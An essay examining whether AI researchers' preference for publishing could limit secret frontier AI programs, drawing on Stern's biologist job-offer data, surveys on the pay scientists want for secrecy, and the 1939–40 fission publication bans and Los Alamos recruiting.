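# Can researchers' preference for open publication constrain covert frontier AI programs?

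## What publication gives a researcher and how secrecy could limit a program

Scientists normally publish their findings in journals, at conferences and on preprint servers, which post papers before peer review. Some employers forbid this. A covert program is a research effort whose existence, results or methods a company or government deliberately hides, and its researchers give up some or all of the credit that open work would have brought them. This has become a practical issue in frontier AI, the research that produces the most capable general AI models at a given time. Governments and companies have strong reasons to hide such work, and the people who can do it come from a field that for years published nearly everything.

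Some observers find this hopeful because it suggests that researchers' preference for publishing could limit secret AI work without governments having to negotiate a limit. They argue that a frontier AI program depends on a small number of unusually able people, who want to publish and can work for other employers who will let them. A program that forbids publication would therefore hire fewer of these people, or only the weaker ones, and fall behind its open rivals.

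The first premise has decent support. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could police a ban on such research, puts the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. It says the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds, but presents that figure only as a common belief.

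The clearest statement of the second premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that researchers prefer employers that let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because doing so builds their reputation among peers and future employers. He added that this motive is probably strongest among the ablest young researchers, who have the most to show. Bostrom gave no data, but at least one founder of a leading company was already acting on the same belief. In a 2016 email to Elon Musk, reproduced in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He also wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, so he evidently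 expected that the company could later do without the hiring advantage.

### What publication supplies

The publication preference is the value a researcher places on being allowed to publish, apart from pay and other conditions. Publishing gives a researcher several different benefits, and an employer who wants to replace them has to replace each one separately.

One thing publication gives a researcher is priority, the recognised credit for being first to a discovery. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1988) wrote that people in science establish private property by giving its substance away. A scientist owns a result in the sense that others attach the scientist's name to it, which they can do only once they have seen it. In economics, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) treat the rule of priority as the incentive that gets scientists to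 disclose knowledge they might otherwise withhold. A secret employer can praise a discovery, but it cannot confer priority, because that requires acknowledgement by the wider field. An outsider who later finds and publishes the same thing will get the credit.

Publication also gives a researcher a reputation that carries over to the next job, because a paper is evidence of skill that strangers can inspect and the current employer does not control. Credit in science tends to go to people who already have it, a pattern Merton named the Matthew effect. In one of Merton's examples, the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two joint papers back to back and alternated the order of their names. The paper addressed to Lewontin's field, where Lewontin was well known and Hubby was not, drew some 525 citations, and its companion drew about 310. If early recognition compounds like this,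 a researcher who spends the first five years of a career in secret work also loses some of the recognition that later work would have earned. An established scientist has less to lose, so famous people may be easier for a covert program to hire than rising ones.

Publication also exposes research to criticism. David (2003) writes in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* that rapid disclosure lets other scientists discard unreliable findings quickly, confirm sound ones, and combine those with other knowledge. Researchers benefit from this even when they dislike it. Their managers also benefit because, as Bostrom notes, they can use publication to benchmark in-house research against outside standards.

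Finally, publishing gives researchers the satisfaction of adding to public knowledge. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David distinguished scientists from technologists on roughly this basis. In their account, the scientific community treats knowledge as a public good and feels some urgency to disclose it, while the technological community cares about the income that private parties earn from discoveries. AI research includes both kinds of people, often in the same building. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) places academic AI researchers mostly on the scientific side, motivated more by novelty, prestige and prizes than by profit.

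How much the preference for open publication constrains a covert program depends partly on why researchers want to publish. If they want papers mainly to get their next job, a secure position or enough money removes most of their objection to secrecy. Money is a poorer substitute if they want the esteem of their field or want to contribute to it.

### Hiding existence, results or methods

Bostrom describes openness as a set of separate dimensions, each of which an organisation can increase or reduce. Three of them matter most for covert programs, and staff lose very different things when each is restricted.

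Hiding methods is the mildest form of secrecy. OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). From GPT-3 onward, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry kept weights closed and training procedures secret. An engineer at such a company cannot publish those procedures, but keeps much of the reputation that would help in finding another job. The engineer can still name the employer and point to a product that millions of people use, and a rival firm will understand the value of that experience.

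Hiding results means keeping a finished model or discovery inside the organization. This can be temporary. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4, which delayed public credit for its staff. The secrecy could also last much longer. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but these are the opinions of people in the field about their own likely working conditions.

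A program can also hide that it exists. Scher's example is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a state effort that hides both its existence and its data centres from outside inspectors. Its staff could not name their employer or explain why they had stopped publishing papers.

AI companies hire easily while hiding their methods, but this is weak evidence that a government could staff a laboratory whose existence it denies. If such a laboratory were short of staff, the shortage might have little to do with publishing, because a hidden program cannot advertise and has to vet everyone it approaches. Outside inspectors can ask to see a known company's code or research plans, but they must first find a hidden program. An organisation can also publish freely on most subjects while one team works in secret, in which case its overall flow of papers reveals very little about the secret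 work.

### How the preference could bind

Secrecy would most directly affect recruitment. Some people will refuse a job that forbids publishing, which is easier when another employer offers similar work without the ban. One such employer is AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, launched in Paris in January 2026. According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, he presents it as an alternative to the increasingly closed frontier companies. Some academics have also turned those companies down. Yet *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) also warns that the companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, so refusals have not stopped them from recruiting academics.

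A ban on publishing could lower the quality of recruits as well as their number. The economist Scott Stern used a simple model of this in a 2004 study of biologists' job offers, which Williams (2015) explains for students in *Scientific workforce*. In the model, a scientist's satisfaction with a job equals the wage plus, if the employer permits open science, α × γ, where γ is the scientist's ability and α is the value of that permission per unit of ability. The most able scientists therefore lose the most from a ban. As an invented example, suppose a ban costs an average researcher the equivalent of $20,000 a year and an outstanding one $200,000. A secret program that offers everyone a flat bonus of $50,000 a year will attract the average researcher but not the outstanding one, and its managers may not notice the loss because they can still fill every post.

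A covert program can remedy the shortage by paying each researcher enough extra to accept the publication ban. Economists call extra pay for an unattractive feature of a job a compensating differential. The program then has a larger wage bill instead of a shortage of people, provided that it can tell who the outstanding researchers are. That is harder when candidates have been working in secret and have no papers to show. Stern's job-offer data indicate roughly how large the payment is for biologists.

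Secrecy could also make the same people less productive, even if none of them cared about publishing. Errors last longer when fewer people can catch them. Compartmentalisation, the practice of giving workers only the information their tasks require, makes this worse because it keeps colleagues as well as outsiders from seeing the work. It is unclear how much this would hurt frontier AI, though. Bostrom observes that developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because capabilities give more opportunities for objective feedback. A team can run its model on hard problems and count the right answers without outside reviewers. Losing outside review would therefore probably damage a covert program's judgement of risk before it slowed the program's progress.

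Finally, people might leave or talk. There is plenty of evidence about why people do so, but little of it concerns publication. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 87% had reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons, often mixed with others. Lists of notable cases may well favour people with a sympathetic story, so the true share could be lower. Still, recent departures from AI companies look similar. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees, lists fear of losing control of the technology, objections to military work and lost trust in management as reasons for leaving. Some also thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside the companies, which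 is closer to a preference for open publication.

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff who object to a non-disparagement clause likewise want to warn the public about harms, not to publish papers. Boasting may be a better sign that researchers want credit they aren't getting. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* said that a culture of boasting about capabilities, along with leaks by insiders, would make it harder to keep models internal.

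### The case that something else can replace publication

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a sponsor will get its staff if it supplies enough of the other things researchers like, such as money, large computers, hard problems and the feeling of serving a cause. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after AI researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and sums of that size can make up for many unwritten papers.

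Computing power may be the more interesting substitute because it appeals to researchers' scientific motives. Scher notes from practitioners' reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to know whether an idea works at scale have to work somewhere with enough computing power to test it. OpenAI (2024) recalls that its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. A university that lets its researchers publish freely may still lack the computing power for their experiments.

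States can also appeal to loyalty, especially in wartime, and some can use exit control, a legal or practical limit on a worker's freedom to leave a job, a town or a country. A scientist who cannot leave may still work badly, but can no longer threaten to go and publish elsewhere. AI systems, which have no careers to protect, now do part of the research, and this could reduce the number of people whose preferences a sponsor has to satisfy.

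The best reply to the sceptics, also from Curi's reporting, is that the shortage that drives up pay gives top researchers enormous leverage over their employers, which they have used to change company policy on regulation. They could presumably use it to protect publishing too, but they may not care enough to do so. The companies' growing secrecy since GPT-3 suggests that many have accepted publishing less in exchange for higher pay. Their leverage also has limits, as when OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

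### What would count as a constraint

Researchers' preference for open publication constrains a covert program if it causes the program to fail, run materially slower, or be exposed. Lesser effects, such as higher salaries, in-house journals and prizes, or discontented staff who keep working, do not count as constraints. Paying each of 500 critical researchers an extra million dollars a year would cost half a billion dollars annually. That would strain a start-up, but a state or large company that already spends many billions on computing could absorb it.

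Complaints about secrecy should also be counted among its drawbacks. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the department's security system needed "major surgery". The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force. Its members included Edward Teller, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*. They were defence scientists, and they made this criticism as advisers to the department.

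A ban on publishing constrains a covert program only if researchers refuse the work, leave, do it worse or reveal it because they cannot publish, or if outsiders notice that their papers have stopped. If a program stalls for lack of chips, or a frightened employee exposes it, that does not show that the ban had any effect. Historical cases can provide some evidence, but they are a skewed sample. A secret project that never started because the right people declined to join would leave few records, and one that is still secret would leave none that outsiders can read.

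## How much pay researchers want for giving up publication

Job offers show more directly than historical cases how much more an employer must pay if it bans publishing. Economists have tried to measure this extra pay, called a compensating differential, by comparing real offers and by asking scientists what they would accept. Most of the people they studied were biologists, so applying the results to frontier AI requires some extrapolation.

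### Why a plain comparison of wages misleads

The difference in average pay between firms that forbid publishing and firms that allow it is a poor measure of how much pay researchers want for giving up publication, because these firms employ different people. Able scientists gain the most from publishing, so they favour firms that permit it, and those firms have to pay well for their ability.

In a hypothetical example, Firm A allows publishing and pays $80,000 to an outstanding biologist who would have wanted $100,000 to work under a ban. Firm B forbids publishing and pays $80,000 to an average biologist who would have accepted $64,000 with permission to publish. Each biologist would take a 20% pay cut to be able to publish. But because the two firms pay the same, anyone who compared only their salaries would conclude that permission to publish is worth nothing.

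Self-selection can exaggerate a pay gap as well as hide one. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) compared the wages of scientists in universities and industry, and found that the gap narrowed from 28% to 13% after adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics.

A further complication is that firms may themselves gain from openness. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, calls this the productivity effect. A firm whose scientists take part in open science hears of new discoveries earlier and can judge them better, so its own research goes faster. Scientists who can credibly threaten to move to another open firm may capture part of that gain as higher pay. Wages at open firms therefore rise for one reason and fall for another. Stern's wage equation combines the two (the notation here is slightly simplified):

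w = β₀γ + (φβ − α)γS

Here w is the wage, γ is the scientist's ability, and S is 1 if the firm permits open science and 0 if it does not. β₀ is the value of a unit of ability to a firm without open science, and β is the extra value that openness adds per unit of ability. The scientist captures a share φ, between 0 and 1, of that extra value. As in the simple model of job satisfaction, α is the value the scientist places on openness per unit of ability. Openness lowers the wage whenever α is larger than φβ.

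The selection problem follows from the same model. Openness has a fixed cost, such as conference travel or staff to approve papers, while its benefits grow with the ability of the people hired, so only firms that expect to attract able scientists will pay for it.

The equation also implies that observed wage differences understate how much scientists value publishing. If a scientist has an ability of 1, β₀ is $100,000, β is $20,000, φ is a quarter and α is $30,000, a closed firm pays $100,000. An open firm pays $100,000 plus $5,000 minus $30,000, or $75,000. The wage difference is $25,000, but the scientist values openness at $30,000. To hire this person away from the open firm, a secret program would have to offer $105,000, which is more than closed firms pay.

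### Stern's comparison of offers to the same person

Stern controlled for ability by comparing several job offers made to the same scientist at about the same time. The scientist's ability is the same across these offers, so it cannot explain why one pays more than another.

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed PhD biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs. He found them among postdoctoral researchers at four American institutions, at two job fairs and on a website where biologists posted their résumés. 107 people reported 223 offers. Stern dropped jobs outside research and people with only one offer, which left 66 people with 166 offers. His salary estimates use 123 of these offers, whose starting salaries averaged about $62,000.

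For each offer he recorded the salary and whether the scientist would have permission to publish in refereed journals. He then estimated an equation of this form:

ln(salary) = a constant for each person + θ × permission to publish + other features of the offer + error

The constant for each person, called a fixed effect, accounts for whatever makes that person attractive to employers in general, including talent that doesn't show on a résumé. θ therefore reflects only the differences among one person's offers. Because the equation uses the logarithm of salary, θ is roughly the proportional change in pay that goes with permission to publish. It estimates φβ − α, the net effect of the two forces in the wage equation. The table gives Stern's results, with the logarithms converted into percentages.

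| What Stern took into account | θ (standard error) | Pay discount where the job permits publishing |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed effects | 0.03 (0.18) | None |
| Fixed effect for each person | −0.27 (0.11) | 24% |
| Fixed effects, promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 (0.10) | 21% |
| Fixed effects and type of employer | −0.18 (0.10) | 16% |
| All of the above | −0.18 (0.10) | 16% |
| All of the above, non-academic offers only | −0.14 (0.08) | 13% |

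Permission to publish appears to make no difference to pay unless the estimate includes fixed effects. Jobs that permit publishing then pay about a quarter less, which is the 25% discount Stern reports in his abstract. The same estimate implies that a secret employer would have to raise pay by about 31%, because the raise is calculated from the lower salary. The non-academic figure, which implies a raise of about 15%, is probably a better guide for a company, since university jobs differ from company jobs in many ways besides publishing.

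Stern published a revised version in a journal in 2004, with the same conclusion. According to Williams, this version used 164 offers to 66 people and put the discount at science-oriented firms lower, at about 20%. The abstract of the published *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* no longer gives a percentage, and in it Stern warns that the findings "depend critically" on the fixed effects. The familiar 25% is therefore near the top of Stern's estimates.

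All of these estimates are imprecise because few offers banned publishing. About 91% allowed it, only about ten did not, and only people who held both kinds of offer provide information about θ. The conventional confidence interval around the 24% discount runs from roughly 5% to 38%. For non-academic offers, the interval includes zero.

It is also unclear how much of the discount is for publishing. Jobs that encourage publication tend to come with other freedoms, and Stern found a similar discount, also about a quarter before controls, for jobs that let biologists continue their postdoctoral projects. When he put the job features into one equation, the coefficient on permission to publish shrank to −0.06 (standard error 0.11), while the coefficient on continuing one's own research was −0.17 (standard error 0.06). The sample is too small to separate these features cleanly, but biologists may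 have been accepting lower pay largely for control over their work. A covert program could give its researchers some of that control and still forbid them to publish.

The method's other assumptions seem better supported. For example, it assumes that the offers are equally serious and that people with several offers resemble people with one. Williams notes that accepted and rejected offers looked comparable in the 2004 version, as did candidates with one offer and those with several. She adds that biologists might accept lower pay now because papers will help them get a better job later, rather than because they love science.

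### What students said they would accept

To estimate how many people would work in secret, an employer needs to know the spread of individual preferences as well as the average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for their reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept, for industrial research jobs that differed only in publishing opportunities. In a hypothetical case, someone who would accept $90,000 with publishing and $108,000 without it requires a 20% premium.

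Sauermann and Roach distinguish this required premium from the compensating differential, which is what the labour market actually pays. The two can differ widely. Suppose there are 100 equally able candidates, of whom 35 do not mind a publication ban and the rest want premiums rising from 1% to 100%. Employers that impose the ban can fill 20 jobs without paying anything extra, however strongly the other candidates feel. To fill 80 jobs, they must pay enough to attract some people who care a good deal about publishing. The premium a covert program must pay therefore depends on its size and on how many other employers also want secrecy.

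Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give up publishing without extra pay, while others were unwilling to give it up at virtually any price. In the study of life scientists, some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

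People who head for industry already care less about publishing than their classmates do. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industrial careers had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary and access to resources. A working paper by Sauermann and Roach (2011) concludes that many of firms' applicants will not accept lower pay in return for permission to publish, and that a firm that wants papers from them may have to pay extra. This helps companies that want to keep their research secret, but a government program that had to recruit professors would be recruiting people who chose a career with more publishing.

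In the 2014 study, candidates who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions wanted more money to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire even when they could publish. The measure of ability partly reflects self-confidence, and confident people may ask for more money. Still, the result fits Stern's assumption that better scientists value openness more.

Candidates who cared about peer recognition or contributing to society wanted more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared about money wanted less. *The Price of Silence* (2011) adds that people who saw papers mainly as a way to get jobs wanted a smaller premium than people who saw them as a way to advance knowledge, other things being equal. An ambitious young researcher may therefore accept less money to stop publishing than an idealistic one would, at least at first.

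Sauermann and Roach surveyed many students, but the jobs were hypothetical, and nobody who claimed to be unwilling to give up publishing at any price had to turn down a real offer. Stern used real job offers but had few of them. Both approaches suggest that many scientists would give up publishing for enough extra pay, but only the surveys tested whether that amount rises with ability, which Stern had assumed.

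### What is known about AI researchers

None of these studies measures what frontier AI staff would want in return for giving up publication. Stern acknowledged that PhD biologists might be an extreme case, with an unusually strong taste for science, and computer scientists could well differ from them in either direction.

The closest evidence concerns where AI researchers take jobs and how much they publish afterwards. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5% to 11%. Five years after moving to one of these firms, researchers' output of AI papers had fallen by about 46%, and their output of all papers by about 57%, relative to researchers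 who took tenure-track jobs.

Many AI researchers have accepted jobs in which they publish less. Their choices deserve more weight than survey answers, but they don't show how much pay researchers want for giving up publication. The people who moved also got different pay, colleagues, computers and research problems, any of which could have persuaded them. The firms also still allowed some publication, and researchers who moved produced more highly cited AI papers even as their total output fell. Some of that fall may reflect work that nobody wanted to write up. The list of firms also leaves out specialist companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

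Miserocchi and colleagues provide better evidence on why young AI researchers publish. They compared researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. For them, a paper is partly a way to get a well-paid job, and it loses some of its value once they have the job. If so, people whom a top company has already hired may want only modest extra pay to give up publishing.

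A secretive employer benefits when other institutions publish, because it can pick recruits by the papers they wrote there. If most of the field stopped publishing, employers would lose one of their main ways of identifying talented researchers before hiring them.

### What the premium would cost

For an illustrative calculation, $1 million a year is a reasonable stand-in for the salary of a good researcher with other options. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that total pay for new PhDs in quantitative research at hedge funds, which compete for graduates in AI, computer science and mathematics, can exceed that amount. The figure is high for an ordinary recruit and far too low for the few people whom AI companies have offered hundreds of millions.

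If a covert program employed 500 such researchers at a base cost of $500 million a year, a 25% premium for giving up publication would add $125 million a year, and a 100% premium would add $500 million.

Computing costs much more than this. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders foresaw costs of billions of dollars a year. Even if that meant only $2 billion, the 25% premium would add about 6% to the program's annual spending and the 100% premium would add 25%. With a budget of $10 billion, the additions would be about 1% and 5%. Stern, by contrast, assumed that salaries made up two-thirds of research spending in his biology firms, so a change in pay noticeably altered the number of scientists a firm could afford. Frontier AI programs spend a larger share of their budgets on computing, which a pay premium doesn't make more expensive.

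The example's weak point is its assumption that the extra pay researchers want for giving up publication rises in proportion to their salary, which nobody has shown. A quarter of the average salary in Stern's sample was about $15,500, while a quarter of $1 million is $250,000. If researchers instead wanted a fixed sum near $15,500, 500 of them would want less than $8 million a year in total, in late-1990s dollars. On the other hand, someone who already earns $1 million may care so little about another $250,000 that the offer has no effect. The 100% case partly allows for this, but a rich researcher who wants a place in the history of the field might turn that down too.

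### People who would refuse at any price

Stern's data cannot show how many biologists would refuse to work under a publication ban. Those who would never accept a ban would probably not apply to a firm that imposed one, and, as Stern points out, firms do not normally make offers that have no chance of acceptance. The average discount therefore comes from people who were at least open to both kinds of job.

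Surveys can identify researchers who would not give up publication for any salary, but an average premium cannot include them. If nine researchers want a 10% premium and a tenth would refuse any sum, the typical premium is 10% and the mean is meaningless. Doubling everyone's pay would still recruit only nine of them. The program loses little if someone else can do the tenth researcher's work, but it loses a great deal if only that researcher knows how to solve a problem the others depend on.

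Sauermann and Roach conclude that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without offering them opportunities to publish. Their finding that the pay researchers want for giving up publication rises with ability makes this plausible, but it does not show that those who refuse are the ablest, or that they would turn down a real offer that included access to a large computer. There may also be more than enough people willing to work without publishing. If a third of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would forgo publishing without extra pay, as a third of the industry-bound students would, nearly 1,700 people would be available, over three times the 500 in the example. A covert program would then run short only if the skills it needed were concentrated among the others.

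## Fission research and the Manhattan Project

Physicists who feared that Nazi Germany would use their results tried twice to stop publication on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The first attempt, in 1939, failed within weeks. The second, in 1940, ended nearly all American publication, although no law required it and the government offered no compensation. Many of the same people then joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. The project kept its existence secret, as well as its results and methods.

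### The failed pact of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

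In New York in January 1939, Szilard heard about fission and urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep silent. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He considered publication basic to scientific morality and also doubted that a chain reaction would work. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

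In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team was the only other group doing similar experiments. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February, raising the idea of secrecy and saying that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and mentioned his own fission work, but not secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which could carry a chain reaction.

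The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to accept a majority vote. When he learned of the French paper, he argued that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that silence would persuade Joliot to withhold his results too, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read theirs.

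On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Physicists would keep their priority and get some of the criticism that publication brings, temporarily losing only their wider public reputation. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper, also knew of the plan.

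Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish at once. He had little sympathy with secrecy in principle, but Weart found that his team had several other reasons. They expected someone to break the pact and publish first, which might cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They knew of only two refugees who were promoting the plan, and might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. They also thought that private copies would reach Germany anyway and, because of an erroneous news release, that the key facts were already leaking out in America. A preference for open publication was therefore only part of why they refused. Much of their resistance came from distrust of their rivals, which better guarantees might have reduced.

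The danger also seemed remote. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) conclude in *Nuclear Fission* that nuclear physicists in 1939 expected any weapon to be built by the next generation. Physicists who thought this were being asked to give up credit now to prevent a harm they hardly believed in.

After Joliot's refusal, the Columbia physicists told the *Physical Review* to print their papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programs.

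### How American physicists stopped publishing in 1940

Fission researchers in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing by the end of 1939 because of the war, but American physicists continued. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, and argued that it should pay young physicists for not publishing. For a physicist who had not yet made a name, he wrote, "refraining from publication means a sacrifice", and some addition to the university salary might be desirable, perhaps from a special fund. He was proposing a compensating differential, nearly sixty years before Stern tried to measure one. Weart thinks Szilard limited the proposal to physicists at the start of their careers because younger men at Columbia had objected to his earlier scheme. The committee did almost nothing, and at its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists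 censor themselves.

Szilard had already started holding back fission research. In February he asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper on nuclear reactor design, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

Anderson and Fermi had also been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and they found that carbon would serve. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but kept it secret at the request of George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist. Later that year German scientists made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart suggests that publishing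 the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their result, though it is much less certain that they would then have built a working reactor, let alone a bomb.

Persuading authors one at a time could not stop every paper. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, describing the first step of that process. They had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

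Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a more reliable system. He had proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council that spring, and became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project, journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about printing. He usually circulated them to the subcommittee and then told the editors whether to print them. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, according to Weart, he had imposed total censorship on American fission research.

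In Weart's 1975 telephone interview, *Gregory Breit*, Breit recalled that some colleagues had been sceptical at first, including one who later admitted that Breit had been right. The fall of France did much to change minds. As German troops pursued the defeated French army, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier but now felt the country was close to a war footing.

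Dating the withheld papers probably made delayed publication easier to accept, but it cannot explain why Breit succeeded, because Weisskopf had offered the French much the same arrangement a year earlier. The more important changes were the greater military threat and the lower risk of being beaten into print. British, French and German researchers had stopped publishing on fission, and part of Joliot's team had escaped to England. Breit also worked through journal editors, so an author who refused to withhold a paper would have had trouble publishing it in an American journal.

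War work absorbed most American physicists, and Smyth reports that the number of papers reaching the committee soon fell almost to zero. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. Soviet physicists also noticed the drop in publications.

### Recruiting for Los Alamos

When J. Robert Oppenheimer began to staff the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1943, he had few open laboratories to compete with. In *Oppenheimer Replies*, Oppenheimer (1954) recalled that almost every competent scientist was already doing military work, and that he recruited from the existing atomic projects, radar and underwater sound. Most recruits therefore exchanged one secret job for another, so their willingness to go is weak evidence of what it would have taken to lure them away from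 a job that let them publish.

The first plan called for about 100 scientists, but the laboratory had almost 4,000 members by the spring of 1945. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961), the official account of the wartime laboratory, describes whole research groups moving there with their equipment. A Princeton group took apart Harvard's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and shipped it to New Mexico, while a Wisconsin group brought two electrostatic generators. These researchers kept their colleagues and instruments, so they gave up less than they would have by moving alone.

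To recruit scientists, Oppenheimer had to reveal enough of the secret to convince them that the job was feasible and might affect the outcome of the war. Many were uneasy about disappearing into the desert for an indefinite period under partly military rule, but most of those he approached came. He credited a "sense of excitement, of devotion and of patriotism", and added that almost everyone knew the job would be part of history if it succeeded. He wrote this while defending himself against charges that he was a security risk, which gave him a reason to stress patriotism, but he did not present it as the only motive. The expectation of a place in history may have partly made up for the lost publications.

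Secrecy caused more trouble in recruiting junior and support staff than in recruiting senior scientists. Senior scientists often wanted to join, and Hawkins found the shortage worst among junior scientists and skilled technicians. Security rules prevented the laboratory from sending recruiters to universities, so it relied on intermediaries, including an official of the national register of scientists. Isolation and restrictions also put off technical and administrative workers. Scientists faced the same drawbacks, but their interest in the work and sense of its importance largely outweighed them. The laboratory struggled to hire junior scientists and support staff because its vacancies were hidden, the labour market was tight and living conditions were poor, and there is little sign that the publication ban added to the difficulty.

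The laboratory also paid no premium for secrecy. It set scientists' salaries either by a government scale based on degrees and experience or by a rule of "no loss no gain" on their previous pay. Under that rule, an academic who had earned $3,000 for ten months would get $3,600 for twelve. Salaries above $400 a month were virtually frozen. Industrial scientists earned more than academics, and technicians often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them. Hawkins calls salary policy the greatest single personnel difficulty, so these scientists did care about money, but the laboratory grew rapidly anyway.

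Some scientists objected more strongly to military rank. The founding letter from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and his adviser James Conant provided for a civilian laboratory at first. According to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, the scientific staff would become commissioned officers in a second phase, no earlier than January 1944. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the physicist Robert Bacher joined but promised to resign the moment that happened. I. I. Rabi agreed only to be a consultant. The project dropped the plan. Bacher's threat may have helped, though Hawkins attributes the decision to the absence of the problems expected with civilian organisation.

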